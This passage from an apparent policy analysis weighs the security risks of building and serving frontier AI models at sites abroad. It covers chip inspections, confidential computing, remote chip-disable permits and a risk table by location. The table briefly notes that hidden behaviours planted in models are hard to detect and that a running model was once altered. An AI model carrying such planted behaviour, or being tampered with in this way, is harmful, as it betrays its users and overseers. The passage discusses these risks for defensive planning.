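Vetting and escorts make it harder for a spy to work near the machines. The draft standard for the highest security level requires two fully vetted people on site at all times, which takes at least nine people working 40 hours a week. A developer could send Americans to do this work, but the host government would control their visas and could put pressure on them while they lived there. Vetting also does not stop remote hacking.

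Encryption during use, often called confidential computing, is meant to protect model weights from the people who run the machines. The weights stay encrypted whenever they are outside a protected area of the hardware. A computer in the developer's home country sends the decryption key only if the remote machine provides a signed report showing that it is running an approved version of the software.

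Encrypting the weights and letting only approved software decrypt them would make it much harder for someone with an administrator's password to read or replace them. Someone who can physically open the server might still succeed. Encryption also does not stop poisoned training data, because the approved software would process it as usual.

Inspectors can compare the chips in a building with shipping records without counting every chip. If 1% of the 500,000 chips the UAE may import in a year were missing, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 were missing, inspectors would need to check about 15,000 for the same chance.

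BIS already has export control staff in the UAE, but counting chips wouldn't show them whether the chips are being used to develop models or to serve them to users. For that, inspectors would need the operator's job records, which could contain research secrets. Someone could also alter the hardware between inspections, and the host country can refuse to let inspectors in.

### Preparing to lose the site

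Storing copies of checkpoints in another country protects a developer's work from a missile strike or seizure. If strict limits on outgoing traffic made sending checkpoints over the network impractical, the developer could fly encrypted drives home once a week. It would then lose about a week of training, plus the travel time, instead of the whole run. It would still lose the chips, though, and would have to guard each copy.

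The ability to disable chips remotely would give a host country less reason to seize a site. In one possible design, each chip works only while it has a current permit, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer or owner keeps in another country. If the host seized the site, the key holder would stop issuing permits, and the chips would stop working when their current permits expired. A seized cluster is most valuable in its first year, before newer ones overtake it, so disabling the chips could deprive the host of most of the benefit.

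The permits would not give the developer its capacity back, and they would let anyone who controlled the signing key shut down working data centers. A fault in the system could do the same by accident. A host might also fear that Washington would use the permits against it. An ordinary chip embargo takes years to do serious damage, while withholding permits would stop chips within days. That speed would strengthen the United States in a short crisis, but it would also give Gulf governments a reason to buy Chinese chips.

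An agreement with the host can rule out disclosure orders, guarantee electricity, and require notice before a closure. In the example of a developer that loses 40% of its development compute for 16 months, six months' notice would let it start replacing the site early and cut the gap to ten months. Its research delay would fall from 6.4 months to 4 if *a* is 1, or from 3.6 to 2.3 if *a* is 0.5. The agreement helps only if the host keeps it in a crisis, when the host has the most reason to break it.

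Brookings points out that a host country can't guarantee a site's physical safety in any negotiation. An enemy isn't bound by agreements with the host and could still launch a missile at the site, though air defenses, hardening and dispersal can limit the damage.

None of these measures replaces lost chips quickly. A developer can do that only if it has enough capacity in other countries, which the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would have encouraged. A better version would limit the share of each developer's research compute in any one country, regardless of who owned the chips. It would need the same job records as a rule about workloads.

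### The risks by location

The ratings in the table combine how likely each event seems with how much it could reduce the home country's lead. They assume an American developer with today's security. "Close ally" means a country such as Canada, Britain or Finland, and "Gulf partner" means the UAE or Saudi Arabia. A dagger (†) marks a judgment based only on argument, with no known case, measurement or law to support it.

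For development, the Gulf has a higher rating than a close ally in every row, but only the rating for attack is based on recorded events. For serving, their ratings differ only for tampering and attack.

| Risk | Work | Home | Close ally | Gulf partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Development | High. Anthropic admits its defenses can't stop advanced state hackers. | High. The same hackers can reach the site over a network. | Very high.† The host's spies and Chinese suppliers add to the danger from hackers. |
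| Theft | Serving | Medium. A thief gets released weights, and rivals are only months behind. | Medium. The thief gets the same weights. | Medium.† Local access makes theft easier, but the site needs few research secrets. |
| Tampering | Development | Medium. Experiments show that hidden behaviors are hard to find, but no state attack is known. | Medium.† The host has access to the hardware but little motive. | High.† The host could keep its access for years and obstruct an investigation. |
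| Tampering | Serving | Low. Eclypsium altered a running model, but a developer can restore a clean copy. | Low.† The developer can restore a clean copy and expect help from local police. | Medium.† The host could alter answers to users again after each repair. |
| Seizure | Development | Low. No foreign government has authority over the site. | Low. The Dutch used emergency powers against a Chinese-owned company, not an American one. | Medium.† The host would lose its chip supply, but the developer could lose months. |
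| Seizure | Serving | Low. No foreign government has authority over the site. | Low.† The developer can move customers to other sites. | Low.† Research would continue, and the seized chips would soon be outdated. |
| Leverage | Development | Low. No foreign government can close the site or ration its power. | Medium. Britain's order to Apple shows that allies use their powers, though they may back down. | High.† Giving in to small demands could cost less than moving. |
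| Leverage | Serving | Low. No foreign government can close the site or ration its power. | Medium. British surveillance law applies most clearly to companies with customers. | Medium.† The host can threaten local business but not the main research program. |
| Attack | Development | Medium. Distance stops most of Iran's weapons, but visitors to one site found a cheap way to disable it. | Medium.† Canada is remote, but Finland borders Russia. | High. Iran has hit Amazon's data centers and threatened Stargate UAE. |
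| Attack | Serving | Low.† Other sites can take over much of the work. | Low.† Other sites can take over much of the work. | Medium. Most of Amazon's customers recovered elsewhere, but some lost data. |
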